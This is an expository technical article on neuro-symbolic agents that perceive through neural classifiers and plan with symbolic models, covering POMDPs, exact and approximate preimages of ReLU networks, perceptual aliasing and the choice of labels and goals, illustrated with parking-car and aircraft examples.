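# Agents that perceive with a neural classifier and decide with a symbolic model

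## What is an agent that perceives with a neural network and decides with symbols?

Some robots, vehicles and software agents combine a neural network with a symbolic program. The neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure has fitted to examples. It takes in raw measurements, such as a camera image or a pair of coordinates, and returns one label from a fixed list. The symbolic program has a finite set of named states and actions, linked by explicit rules, and uses the label to compute an action. Researchers call the combination a neuro-symbolic agent and the label a percept. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, give the examples of a self-driving car that uses an image classifier for vision and an aircraft controller whose collision-avoidance system uses a neural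 network for decision support.

### Once round the loop

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's state consists of the aircraft's distance in metres from the centre line and the angle in degrees between its heading and that line. A camera takes an image of 360 by 200 pixels, and TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, estimates the two numbers from it. Păsăreanu and colleagues sort these estimates into a few classes so that they can treat the network as a classifier. A controller uses the estimated classes to choose a steering action. The aircraft then moves, and the camera takes its next image from the new position.

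A classifier for a set of classes C maps an input x to a probability vector f(x), a list of scores, one for each class in C, that add up to one. A fixed rule then selects the class with the highest score, called the top class, and a second rule settles ties. The top class is the percept, and in the basic design the decision model does not receive the other scores. The decision model may also keep a small memory of its own. The memory and the percept together make up the agent's symbolic state, from which it chooses the action.

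Engineers call the whole cycle a closed loop. The action moves the aircraft, so the network's output at one moment affects its input at the next. A wrong heading estimate may steer the aircraft to a place where the camera takes a picture unlike anything in the training data.

### The parking car

*Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller example that can be worked through step by step on paper. A car moves in a square whose sides run from 0 to 4. Its position is any pair of real numbers (x, y) in the square, so the world has infinitely many states. A neural network with one hidden layer of 14 neurons takes the two coordinates and returns one of 16 labels, one for each cell of a 4 by 4 grid. There are two parking spots and five actions: up, down, left, right and park. The car's memory holds only the parking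 spot it currently prefers.

Moving up or down shifts the car by 1. Moving left or right also shifts it by 1, but with probability 0.2 the car slips upward by 1 as well. The car may park only when its percept equals the label that the network gives to the preferred spot. When the other spot is closer according to the labels, the car switches its preference with probability 0.5.

Suppose the car is at (2.3, 1.4) and prefers a spot in cell (4, 2), and the other spot is far away in cell (1, 4). The network gives cell (3, 2) a score of, say, 0.93 and spreads the rest over the other fifteen cells, so the percept is (3, 2). The sensible action is to move right. With probability 0.8 the car arrives at (3.3, 1.4), the label changes to (4, 2), and it can park. Otherwise it lands at (3.3, 2.4) with the label (4, 3) and has to move down before it can park.

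A real car would hardly need a network for this, since rounding the two coordinates would be enough. The toy example is useful because its network is small enough for Yan and colleagues to compute its whole behaviour, including its borders between cells, which follow the grid only approximately.

### The vocabulary of the decision model

The symbolic part of the agent needs a model of what actions do. The simplest is a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. A reward is a number assigned to a state or action. A strategy, or policy, is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, based on what the agent has observed so far.

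To compare strategies that run forever, modellers usually add up discounted rewards, where a reward k steps from now is multiplied by β^k for some β between 0 and 1. The parking car earns 1000 at every step at which it appears to be in its preferred spot. With β = 0.8, a reward of 1000 is worth 512 if it is three steps away and about 107 if it is ten steps away. Discounting therefore gives the car a reason to arrive sooner. If it arrives after four moves and stays put, it collects 1000 × 0.8⁴ / (1 − 0.8) = 2048 in total, compared with 2560 if it arrives after three.

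In a Markov decision process, the strategy has access to the full state. The parking planner gets only a cell, and each cell contains infinitely many positions. The problem is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which every state yields an observation and the strategy may use only the observations and its own past actions. The agent uses these to compute its belief, a probability distribution over the states the world may be in, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and percept. For example, a car may be equally likely to be at (1.6, 1.4), (2.3, 1.4) or (2.8, 1.7). If the agent then receives the label (3, 2), this rules out the first position, which lies in cell (2, 2), and the other two each have probability one half.

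With a second car in the square, the result of a move depends on what both cars do. A stochastic game models this situation. Several agents choose actions, and the next state is random, with probabilities that depend on their joint choice. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) uses a red and a blue car that choose actions at the same time and have directly opposed objectives.

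Probabilistic model checking is the usual way to analyse such models. A program builds the full model and computes the answer to a question that the user has written in temporal logic, a notation for statements with words like "eventually" and "until". For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues ask for the probabilities that it ever strays more than 8 metres from the centre line and that it ever turns more than 35 degrees away from it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish between using the technique for verification, which checks whether a requirement always holds, and for strategy synthesis, which computes a strategy that makes it hold.

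### Neighbouring designs

Robots separated perception from planning long before neural networks could perceive well enough to be useful. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, located blocks and doorways with hand-written vision routines and passed the results to a logical planner. Later research on driving included systems that kept this separation and systems that did not. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces one line from ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands, to PilotNet, which did the same with a modern network on real roads. Between direct steering and hand-built perception it places DeepDriving, whose network predicted a few quantities relevant to driving and left control to another component. Commercial developers meanwhile kept separate modules for perception, prediction,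 planning and control for about two decades, and learned components gradually took over more of the perception.

ALVINN and PilotNet are end-to-end networks, which map sensor readings to driving commands and are trained on a single objective. The car industry has recently moved a long way in this direction. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, report that by 2024 and 2025 such networks had begun to outperform modular systems in driving performance and passenger comfort. Tesla's version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain the shift by the long tail of rare traffic situations, which are too numerous for engineers to write a rule for each. Guan and colleagues add that a detector that scores well on detection may help the planner little, and that a discrete summary of the scene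 discards sensor information. These are serious objections to any design that reduces the scene to a list of labels. However, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) credits end-to-end systems with simplicity but describes their lack of interpretability as a major difficulty.

The boundary between end-to-end systems and neuro-symbolic agents is less sharp than the names suggest. Many systems now labelled "end-to-end" contain object lists, maps or occupancy grids. Guan and colleagues call them end-to-end because their training couples all these parts to the final driving plan. In a neuro-symbolic agent, the planner is a separate model that a person can write down and change without retraining the network.

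Another related system is a neural controller that works from exact state variables. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write the controller's observation as h(s, ξ), where s is the true state and ξ stands for everything else that affects the sensor, such as lighting and weather. If the sensor passes the state through unchanged, h(s, ξ) = s, and the network computes its action from the exact state. Most verification research has dealt with this case. Verification is much harder with a camera because one state can produce a great many images.

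The parking network also takes exact coordinates as input but, unlike a controller, it outputs a label, not an action. This distinction can be slight. Yan and colleagues also model an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks take as input the relative altitude of two aircraft, the climb rate of one of them and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The networks return one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". If the aircraft followed the advisories automatically, the networks would in effect be the controller. In the model, the advisory is only a percept, because the pilot has a level of trust in the system, from one to four, and may choose an acceleration that departs from the advice.

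Finally, a network may write the plan itself. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models 360 tasks in PDDL, the standard notation for stating what each action requires and changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them and the best classical planner 234. With random strings in place of all the meaningful names, the model still solved 231. GPT-3.5, a few years older, had solved none. These results greatly weaken one traditional argument for the symbolic half, that networks cannot plan. The classical planner still guarantees that its plans are valid, whereas Corrêa and colleagues had to run every plan from a language model through a separate checker. It also needs far less computing power, since it runs on a single processor core. The experiment does not test perception, because the tasks are already written in symbols.

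### Reasons for the split, and its price

An end-to-end network has to learn both recognition and decision-making in the same weights. In their paper on the two cars, Yan and colleagues argue that taking decision-making out of the network makes it smaller and easier to train. They offer this as a motive, not as a measured result.

Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, on household tasks in two simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. In their agent, a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, explores the rooms and collects facts such as "the apple is inside the fridge". A search guided by a language model then looks for a plan, using only actions that a PDDL model permits. With a network of 4 billion parameters, the agent completed 94.5% of the VirtualHome tasks and 90.3% of the ALFWorld tasks. A network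 of 27 billion parameters from the same family, choosing each action directly from the images, completed 62.5% and 26.9%.

The comparison is not quite even, because the split agent had a formal model of what every action does, while the direct agent had only error messages. Another result suggests that this formal model mattered more than the split itself. When the large network received the collected facts and planned from them in free text, with extended reasoning, it succeeded on 59.0% of tasks in VirtualHome and 16.9% in ALFWorld, worse than when it acted directly from the images. The split alone did help the smaller networks. The success rate of the one with 4 billion parameters rose from 5.5% to 47.0% in VirtualHome and from 1.5% to 5.6% in ALFWorld, still far below the 94.5% and 90.3% it reached with the formal model and the search.

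In their single-car paper, Yan and colleagues name three further advantages: interpretable decisions, room for expert knowledge, and provable guarantees. The parking car has all three in a small way. People can trace an action back to a percept and a belief. The designer wrote the rule about when the car may park in one line, so the car doesn't have to learn it from thousands of examples. In a version with one spot and no obstacles, their algorithm bounded the best achievable reward from one starting belief between 2047.9989 and 2048.0000, which is the value of a four-move trip. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) makes a similar case for robots, arguing that end-to-end policies are opaque.

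None of this extends to the network that produces the labels, however. Why it gave an image a particular label is as hard to explain as in any other network, and a proof about the planner holds only if the labels are right. The planner also receives only the labels, so it can't distinguish between situations that share one. The positions (2.1, 1.1) and (2.9, 1.9) produce the same percept, although one step to the right takes the car from the first position to the near side of the next cell, and from the second almost to the wall of the square. Things that aren't on the list of labels are a worse problem, because a fallen tree, for example, must then be given some other label or left out. Most of the remaining failures of Albinhassan and colleagues' agent were of this sort. A fork that blended into a tabletop never entered the list of facts, so the agent couldn't pick it up even if it planned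 correctly.

The value of a proof about such an agent therefore depends on how the modeller describes the network, and there are two traditions for doing this. Yan and colleagues treat the trained network as an exactly known function of the state and compute from its weights which label each state receives. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the camera and network together as a black box and replace them with measured error rates. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) refines this second approach by using separate error rates for each environmental condition.

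## How does a classifier divide a continuous world into percepts?

A program can use the weights of a small trained network to compute an exact map of the state space, with a border wherever the percept changes. The map shows where the network's percepts differ from those its designer intended.

### From scores to a percept

The perception function assigns each state the class with the highest score. If several classes share the highest score, a tie-breaking rule picks one of them, so every state has exactly one percept.

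A modeller has to state the tie-breaking rule even though ties occur only on the borders between classes, which normally have no area. Suppose the labels followed the grid perfectly and the parking car stood at x = 2, on the border between two columns. A move to the right by exactly 1 would take it to the next border, and it would stay on borders for as long as it drove. In their single-car model, Yan and colleagues assign a border point to the cell at its lower left. They use the same rule for a regular grid in their two-car paper, where cars at (2, 3) and (3.1, 1.7) receive the labels (2, 3) and (4, 2). For a trained network, they break ties by ranking the sixteen cells in a fixed order.

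The perception function may also depend on the agent's memory. For example, a car could switch to a more accurate sensor as it approaches its preferred spot. Each memory state then has its own classifier and its own map.

The preimage of a percept is the set of all states that the perception function maps to it. Since every state has exactly one percept, the preimages cover the state space without overlapping. The perception partition divides each preimage into as few connected regions as possible. A connected region is all in one piece, so a percept that occurs in two separate places has two regions.

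### A classifier with one hidden unit

Suppose a world has a single coordinate x between 0 and 4, and the designer wants percept A for x below 2 and percept B for x above 2. The network has one hidden unit, a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the larger of 0 and its input. Here the unit computes h = max(0, x − 1). Class A always scores 1.2, and class B scores h. A real classifier would turn these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which preserves their order and so doesn't change the top class.

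Up to x = 1, the unit's output h is 0 and A has the larger score. Beyond that, h rises at the same rate as x and reaches 1.2 at x = 2.2. The network therefore returns A up to 2.2 and B beyond it, assuming ties go to A. Every x between 2 and 2.2 gets the wrong label. This strip has length 0.2 out of a total of 4, so accuracy on uniformly distributed points is 95%.

Training could easily leave such a flaw. With fifty uniformly distributed training points, the chance that none falls in the strip is 0.95^50, or about 8%. When none does, the network classifies every training point correctly.

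The network's errors depend on position. Although its accuracy is 95%, it is always wrong at x = 2.1 and never wrong at x = 1. An agent that looks three times from x = 2.1 gets the wrong percept, A, each time. If errors occurred independently with probability 0.05 at each look, three in a row would happen about once in 8,000 attempts. Looking again from the same place therefore does not help, but a step to the right may. The accuracy also depends on where the agent spends its time. On points spread uniformly from 1.9 to 2.3, the same network is right only half the time.

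B is also more reliable than A. An agent that receives B can be certain that x is above 2. If it receives A, and all positions were equally likely beforehand, there is about a 9% chance (0.2/2.2) that x is above 2. A planner that contains the classifier's actual border can allow for this, because it takes A to mean that x is at most 2.2, which is always correct.

### Why the regions have flat faces

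Each hidden unit in the parking network computes max(0, ax + by + c) from the position (x, y), with its own a, b and c. The line ax + by + c = 0 separates the positions where the unit outputs 0 from those where its output increases linearly. The network's 14 hidden units produce at most 14 such lines, which cut the parking square into pieces. Within a piece, each unit's output is either 0 throughout or linear throughout, so every class score is a linear function of x and y, and two classes tie along a straight line. A border between percepts can therefore bend only where it crosses a hidden unit's line.

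So each percept's preimage consists of one or more polygons. In more than two dimensions the pieces are polytopes, solid shapes with flat faces, each defined by a finite list of linear inequalities. The same holds for networks with several layers. In *The inverse problem for neural networks*, Forets and Schilling (2023) recall an old result that, for every network with piecewise linear units, the preimage of a flat-faced set is a union of flat-faced sets, and a program can compute it.

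For the parking network, Yan and colleagues computed 62 polygons for the 16 labels, nearly four per label. Some of the extra polygons arise because the computation can split a region where a hidden unit switches, even though the percept stays the same. In the toy classifier, it splits A's region at x = 1, where the hidden unit switches, and returns one piece from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 2.2. The network for a larger parking square, with sides of length 8 and 64 labels, has only 15 hidden units.

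A classifier can divide a square into a regular grid without hidden units. If it gives the cell with centre c the score c·p − |c|²/2 at position p, the highest score goes to the cell whose centre is nearest to p, which is the cell that contains p. One of the two perception functions in the two-car paper is a linear model of this kind, with borders exactly at 1, 2 and 3 in each direction. The other is a trained ReLU network with 10 hidden units, which divides the same square into irregular regions. The network is the worse map of this square, but it serves as a stand-in for classifiers of real sensor data, for which nobody has a formula.

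### Working backwards through the layers

*Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) describes the method that produced the 62 polygons. The method starts at the network's output and works backward one layer at a time.

Linear inequalities describe the set of outputs for which class i has the highest score, since score i must be at least as large as each of the others. Applying softmax does not change this set because it preserves the order of the scores.

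The next step back goes through a linear layer, which turns its input z into y = Wz + a, where W is a matrix and a is a vector. Suppose the outputs have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities, written in matrix form as b − Ay ≥ 0. Substituting for y gives (b − Aa) − AWz ≥ 0, which is a list of linear inequalities on the layer's input.

A ReLU layer takes more work because each of its n units can be on or off, which makes 2^n patterns. Within one pattern the layer is linear, because it keeps the values of the units that are on and replaces the others with zero. The method substitutes this linear function into the inequalities, then adds the conditions that the layer's input is at least 0 for every unit that is on and at most 0 for every unit that is off. Each pattern yields one polytope, which may be empty, and the preimage is the union of them all. The method then carries each polytope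 back separately, layer by layer, to the network's input.

For example, in the toy classifier, A has the top score when 1.2 − h ≥ 0, and the hidden unit's input is z = x − 1.

- With the unit on, h = z. The inequalities are z ≤ 1.2 and z ≥ 0, so x lies between 1 and 2.2.
- With the unit off, h = 0. The condition 1.2 ≥ 0 always holds, and only z ≤ 0 remains, so x lies between 0 and 1.

For B the condition is h ≥ 1.2. With the unit off, h is 0, so no point satisfies the condition. With the unit on, the condition becomes x ≥ 2.2. The point 2.2 is in both answers, so the tie-breaking rule has to assign it to one of them.

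Many other kinds of layer fit into this scheme. Convolution and average pooling are linear. Max-pooling, which returns the largest of several values, can be built from linear functions and ReLUs, because max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b).

### What a regular grid misses

A simpler method is to lay a fine grid over the state space and give each cell a single percept. Matoba and Fleuret measured how well this works for a network that advises pilots how to turn when another aircraft approaches. Its three inputs are the two coordinates of one aircraft's position relative to the other and the angle between the aircraft. Its five outputs are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. They divided each of the three axes into g parts and counted the cells whose eight corners did not all get the same advice.

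With g = 40, these mixed cubes made up 5.1% of the total, or about 3,300 of 64,000. With g = 200, they made up 1.0%, or about 80,000 of 8 million. Borders between regions are surfaces, so halving the width of the cubes halves the mixed share but quadruples the number of mixed cubes. The true shares are, if anything, higher, because a border can enter a cube without separating its corners.

A cautious safety analysis has to assume that any advice that occurs somewhere in a mixed cube could occur anywhere in it. It therefore counts some unreachable positions as reachable, and these lead to more false positions at the next step. Matoba and Fleuret warn that a 1% overestimate in one step may grow considerably over a whole encounter. An analysis that uses exact preimages avoids this because it handles each of the five regions of advice as a whole.

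Taking one point as representative of each cell leads to the opposite error. In the toy world, a grid of width 0.5 has a cell from 2 to 2.5, and the percept at its midpoint, 2.25, is B. A planner that relied on the midpoint would expect B throughout the cell, but the network returns A from 2 to 2.2. Yan and colleagues rule out arbitrary grids because their planning method requires every state in a region to have the same percept.

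A grid may also miss a small region altogether. Matoba and Fleuret describe a highly accurate network from earlier work on the same system, in which patches of "strong right" lay entirely inside a region of "weak right". A pilot could be told to turn hard, then gently, then hard again while the danger was receding. The reference table the network was meant to imitate had no such patches. High accuracy did not rule them out, because accuracy measures the size of the misread area, not its shape.

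### Pedestrians and pursuers

In the parking square, we can compare the network's borders with the intended grid, but other classifiers have no such reference. In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), Yan, Santos and colleagues trained a ReLU network on PIE, a public video dataset of pedestrians, to estimate whether a person is about to cross the road in front of a car. The network takes the pedestrian's previous position (x₁, y₁) and current position (x₂, y₂) relative to the vehicle and classifies the pedestrian as "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" to cross. These three classes are its percepts.

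The regions of this classifier are four-dimensional polytopes, so Yan and colleagues plot slices of them by fixing some coordinates and varying the rest. This is easy with a ReLU network, because each fixed coordinate contributes a constant that can be added to the first layer's biases. The slice is then the exact partition of a network with fewer inputs.

The borders in these slices are far from a regular grid, but some features make sense. When x₂ is at least as large as x₁, the pedestrian is standing still or moving away from the road, and the percept is generally "unlikely". Yan and colleagues also describe the estimates as cautious when the first position is far from the vehicle.

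No line on the road separates pedestrians who are likely to cross from those who are very likely to, so nobody can mark out a misread strip as in the toy world. Two pedestrians may take the same two steps, and then one crosses and the other doesn't. The partition still determines what the percept means in the decision model. "Likely" stands for a definite set of pairs of positions, and the vehicle chooses its speed knowing only that the pair is in this set.

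The same paper includes a pursuit game in a square of 3 by 3 cells, in which the pursuer learns its own position only through a classifier. Yan and colleagues trained two networks of 14 hidden units for it, one fairly precise and one coarse. The precise one produces 48 polytopes and the coarse one 50, so the number of regions hardly indicates how well they fit the cells. With the coarse network, a pursuer in the cell labelled E received the percept G, and one step later, in cell B, it received the percept A. Such errors always occur at the same positions, so an opponent with full knowledge of the network can exploit them.

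### How large the network can be

The number of on-off patterns doubles with each added hidden unit, and the exact method's running time appears to double with it. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) timed the method on two small tasks. Computing one preimage took an average of 3,175 seconds for a parking classifier with four labels and 20 hidden units, and 6,363 seconds for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 21 hidden units each. Both averages work out to about 0.003 seconds per pattern. At that rate, a network with 30 hidden units would need more than five weeks for one label.

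Much of this work is unnecessary. Twenty lines cut a plane into at most 211 pieces, so nearly all of the parking classifier's million or so patterns are empty. Matoba and Fleuret point out that their method's practical usefulness depends on such limits and on programs that exploit them. In general, however, computing exact preimages is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle, a problem with no known fast algorithm.

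PREMAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, computes approximations instead. An under-approximation contains only states that produce the percept, and an over-approximation contains every state that produces it. When a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, PREMAP bounds its output between two straight lines. In the toy classifier, the hidden unit's output lies between x − 1 and 0.75x for all x from 0 to 4. The upper bound guarantees A when 0.75x ≤ 1.2, or x ≤ 1.6. The lower bound rules out A when x − 1 > 1.2, or x > 2.2. The states between 1.6 and 2.2 remain undecided.

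The method then splits the range and repeats the calculation on each part. Splitting at x = 2 is enough here. To the right of 2 the unit is always on, so its output is known exactly and A holds up to 2.2. To the left of 2 the upper line drops to 0.5x, which stays below 1.2, so A is guaranteed everywhere.

Zhang and colleagues obtained the following averages on the two tasks that they also solved exactly. Coverage is the approximation's volume as a share of the true preimage's volume.

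| Network | Method | Polytopes | Time (seconds) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 20 hidden units | exact | 13 | 3,175 | 100% |
| | under-approximation | 4 | 1.1 | 94.5% |
| | over-approximation | 4 | 1.1 | 108.1% |
| Collision avoidance, 21 hidden units | exact | 131 | 6,363 | 100% |
| | under-approximation | 15 | 10.8 | 90.8% |
| | over-approximation | 1 | 1.0 | 104.1% |

Approximation also makes larger networks manageable. The largest controller in these tests had two hidden layers of 256 units, far too large for the exact method. On a restricted range of inputs, PREMAP covered 75% of the preimage with 677 polytopes in just under ten minutes.

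Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, use randomised decision trees to propose candidate regions for the preimage, then refine them by further sampling. Their method guarantees, with high confidence, that the regions contain few wrong points and cover most of the preimage. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses approximate preimages during training to help find whole regions where a network violates its safety conditions. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) proposes a form of network whose preimages are exact by construction, because inverting each nonlinear step reduces to finding a single number, a radius. Networks of this form can provably approximate any continuous function, but a designer has to build the classifier this way from the start.

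### When the input is a picture

The exact method requires that the network have piecewise linear units and that its input be the state itself. Smooth units such as the sigmoid generally produce curved borders between percepts, so a modeller must first replace the network with a piecewise linear approximation. The requirement on the input is harder to meet. The parking network takes the state as its input, but the taxiing aircraft's network takes a camera picture of 72,000 pixels.

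Current methods cover very little even of the space of pictures. Zhang and colleagues applied PREMAP to a classifier of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, but only to small changes around one given image. When each pixel could change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method needed 563 polytopes and about six minutes to cover 75% of the variants that the network classifies correctly.

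Even a complete preimage would be only a set of pictures, nearly all of them unlike any photograph, and would not show where on the taxiway an aircraft would have to be to take them. Two pictures taken from the same position may also yield different percepts, so a modeller cannot divide the taxiway into regions with one percept each. The modeller can at most assign each position a probability for each percept, which Păsăreanu and colleagues estimate from test images.

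## Which percepts should the classifier report, and should the goal refer to them?

A designer chooses the classifier's labels before training it and states the agent's goal before planning begins. The planner can only partly compensate for poorly chosen labels, and it will pursue a badly stated goal as readily as a good one.

### States that share a label

*Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Bosquetti et al., 2026) describes an agent on a line of five positions, 0 to 4, with its goal at 2. It starts at one of the other four positions at random and can move left or right. In one version, each attempt to move succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, so a successful move takes two attempts on average. An agent that sees its exact position therefore needs an average of two attempts from 1 or 3 and four from 0 or 4, or three over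 all starting positions.

Now suppose the agent receives only two labels, "far" at 0 and 4 and "near" at 1 and 3. Positions 1 and 3 need opposite moves, so a rule with one fixed move per label fails to reach the goal from some starting positions. An agent that moves left or right at random, with equal probability, reaches the goal in ten steps on average. An agent with memory can reduce the average to about 4.7 steps. For example, if it moves right from "near" and then receives "far", it must be at 4.

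A different pair of labels removes the problem. If 0 and 1 share the label "left side" and 3 and 4 share "right side", the agent moves right when the classifier reports "left side" and left when it reports "right side". It then needs three steps, the same number as with full sight, and the list does not get longer.

Researchers call the trouble with "near" and "far" perceptual aliasing. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, proves that a rule can choose an acceptable action from the percept alone exactly when the states behind each percept have at least one acceptable action in common. The action such a rule picks for a percept must be acceptable in all of that percept's states, and conversely, picking a common action for each percept gives the rule. Positions 1 and 3 have no useful move in common, so they need different percepts, while 0 and 1 both need "right" and can share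 one.

The condition concerns actions, so a shared label can be harmless. A car that receives "object ahead" for both a pedestrian and a cardboard box can brake for both. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives an example with two dark rooms, one containing a treasure and the other a tiger. The agent observes only darkness in both, yet it can act optimally from its latest observation alone. But the shared observation makes learning harder, because an algorithm that estimates the value of "dark" has to use one number for two rooms with very different values.

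*Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes two early ways of dealing with aliasing. Whitehead and Ballard had the agent identify ambiguous states and avoid them, and Chrisman gave the agent a short-term memory. The paper's own method removes the ambiguity by adding visual features step by step, in effect lengthening the list of percepts.

### The price of more labels

Each extra label needs its own training examples. If a designer samples 1,600 positions at random, each cell gets about 100 of them when there are 16 equal cells, but only about 25 when there are 64. Labels for rare events are even harder to learn, because the data may contain very few examples of them.

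More labels also mean more work for the planner. Yan and colleagues solved both the small parking square, with 16 labels, and the larger one, with 64. The cells are the same size in both, so the second model covers a larger area rather than the same area in finer detail. The planner stores its results as functions that assign a number to each region of the square. With obstacles and a starting belief over five positions, these functions had 47,719 regions in total in the smaller model and 547,753, more than eleven times as many, in the larger one.

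The labels account for only part of this increase. The larger square also has four obstacles instead of one, and its best trip takes twelve moves instead of four. Longer trips add regions because two positions with the same label may have different labels after the same move, and the planner must then split the region that contains them. Yan and colleagues did not try finer labels on the same square, so they did not measure the effect of finer labels alone.

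Whether finer labels would help depends on how far the agent moves. In the single-car model, a move is exactly as long as a cell is wide. If the labels followed the grid, a given move would take every car in a cell to the same next cell, and one label per cell would be enough to plan a route. In the two-car game of Yan and colleagues, a move covers only half a cell. A car at x = 2.1 that moves right stays in its column, while a car at x = 2.6 leaves it. Labels half as wide would distinguish these two cars, but the 4 by 4 square would then need 64 of them. Each agent perceives the positions of both cars, so the number of percepts would rise from 256 to 4,096.

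### Choosing the vocabulary

Most designers write the list of labels by hand. In the parking models the list is a grid, and in the aircraft model it is the nine advisories that the collision-avoidance system issues. A list made for people may not match the decisions that depend on it. In the aircraft model, each advisory comes with three suggested accelerations, but the nine advisories have only five different sets of suggestions. For example, "do not climb" has the same three as "descend at least 1500 feet per minute". The extra labels are still useful because the previous advisory determines which of nine networks produces the next one.

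Another approach starts from the planner's needs. In *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) call this the optimal observability problem. Given a complete model of the world, the designer must determine whether a limited number of labels can be assigned to states so that the expected cost of reaching the goal stays within a set limit. No algorithm can answer this in every case, but the problem becomes solvable if the agent has to choose each action from its current percept alone. Zvizdenco and colleagues developed faster methods for such restricted versions, which handle instances about a thousand times larger than before.

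One restricted version of the question is where to put sensors. In a grid of 3 by 3 cells with the goal in the bottom right corner, an agent that always sees its position needs 2.25 steps on average. Zvizdenco and colleagues show that two sensors are enough to match this, for example in the two cells above the goal. The agent moves down when a sensor detects it and right otherwise.

These methods assume that the sensors report the chosen labels without error. A designer who uses a neural classifier would still need to find out whether a network can learn those labels. The methods also need a finite model of the world, which a designer often lacks at this stage.

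### Symbols learned from interaction

A robot can also learn its own labels. Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, tested this in simulation with a robot arm and two to four blocks on a table. They recorded 160,000 random pick-and-place actions and trained a network to predict how each action would move each block. A narrow layer in the middle of the network pushes its values towards 0 or 1. After training, these binary values serve as symbols for the blocks and for relations between pairs of blocks, though the researchers did not specify what any symbol should mean.

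The program then translated all the recorded actions into symbols and counted how often each action had each symbolic effect. It sampled 100 planning problems from these counts, each with one possible effect per action, and gave them to a classical planner. Sampling raises the chance of finding a plan that depends on a less common effect. Planning with the full distribution of effects solved 71.7% of the tasks whose target was one random action away and 28.9% of those five actions away. Planning with only the most frequent effect solved 62.4% and 22.3%.

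These rates are low for a method meant to make planning easy. One reason is that a symbol covers many arrangements of blocks, and the same action may succeed in one and fail in another. Dogangun and colleagues therefore trained a second network without the binary restriction. Its average prediction error was 2.0 centimetres, compared with 3.3 for the binary network. The second network simulates each symbolic plan before the robot executes it, and the program accepts the plan if the predicted final positions lie within 7 centimetres of the target.

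Of the plans that passed this check, 94.2% succeeded when the robot executed them, and 90.9% of the rejected plans failed. If no plan passes, the program searches for one in the continuous positions. About 60% of the problems didn't need this search, and the symbolic planner solved them in 0.006 seconds on average, compared with 0.93 seconds for the search. Overall, the combined method succeeded about as often as continuous search alone. The learned symbols helped produce candidate plans quickly, but the method's reliability came from a model that doesn't use them.

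Random exploration limits the vocabulary because it seldom produces some of the events that long plans need. Dogangun and colleagues report that most symbolic planning failures occur when no learned rule covers the required step. Replanning after every action raised the success rate on five-action tasks from 60% to 72%, but nearly all the gain came from the continuous search.

The goal in this experiment is a position for each block, to within 5 centimetres. The symbolic planner aims only for the symbols that the target arrangement produces, so it can reach all of them and still leave a block in the wrong place. The check compares positions, so it catches most of these cases.

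### Goals stated in percepts

The parking car has no such check, and it earns its reward for the right percept whatever its actual position. Its penalty for hitting an obstacle does depend on its actual position. The penalty in the aircraft model also depends on actual position, and it applies when the two aircraft are within 100 feet of each other in altitude just before they lose horizontal separation.

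In the two-car game, every part of the reward depends on percepts, including the crash, which happens when both cars appear to be in the same cell. If the labels follow the grid, cars at (2.1, 1.1) and (2.9, 1.9) count as crashed even though they are more than a cell's width apart, while cars at (2.95, 1.5) and (3.05, 1.5), a tenth of a cell apart, do not.

Rewards that depend only on percepts make the computation simpler. The planning algorithms of Yan and colleagues require a reward that is constant within each of finitely many regions. A reward over percepts is constant within each region of the perception partition, so the planner needs no additional regions. This advantage is limited, because a reward over true states also meets the requirement if it is constant within flat-faced zones, as the obstacle penalty is. A penalty that grows smoothly with the distance from the parking spot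 does not meet it, unless the designer approximates the penalty in steps.

A better argument for having the goal refer to percepts is that the agent can observe them. In operation, the car and its owner may both be unable to find out the true position, but a percept is always available. A planner doesn't need to observe the reward because it can compute an expected reward from its belief, whereas a robot that learns from its own experience needs some signal of success. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, notes that a robot learning from images usually needs a perception system just to determine whether it has completed its task.

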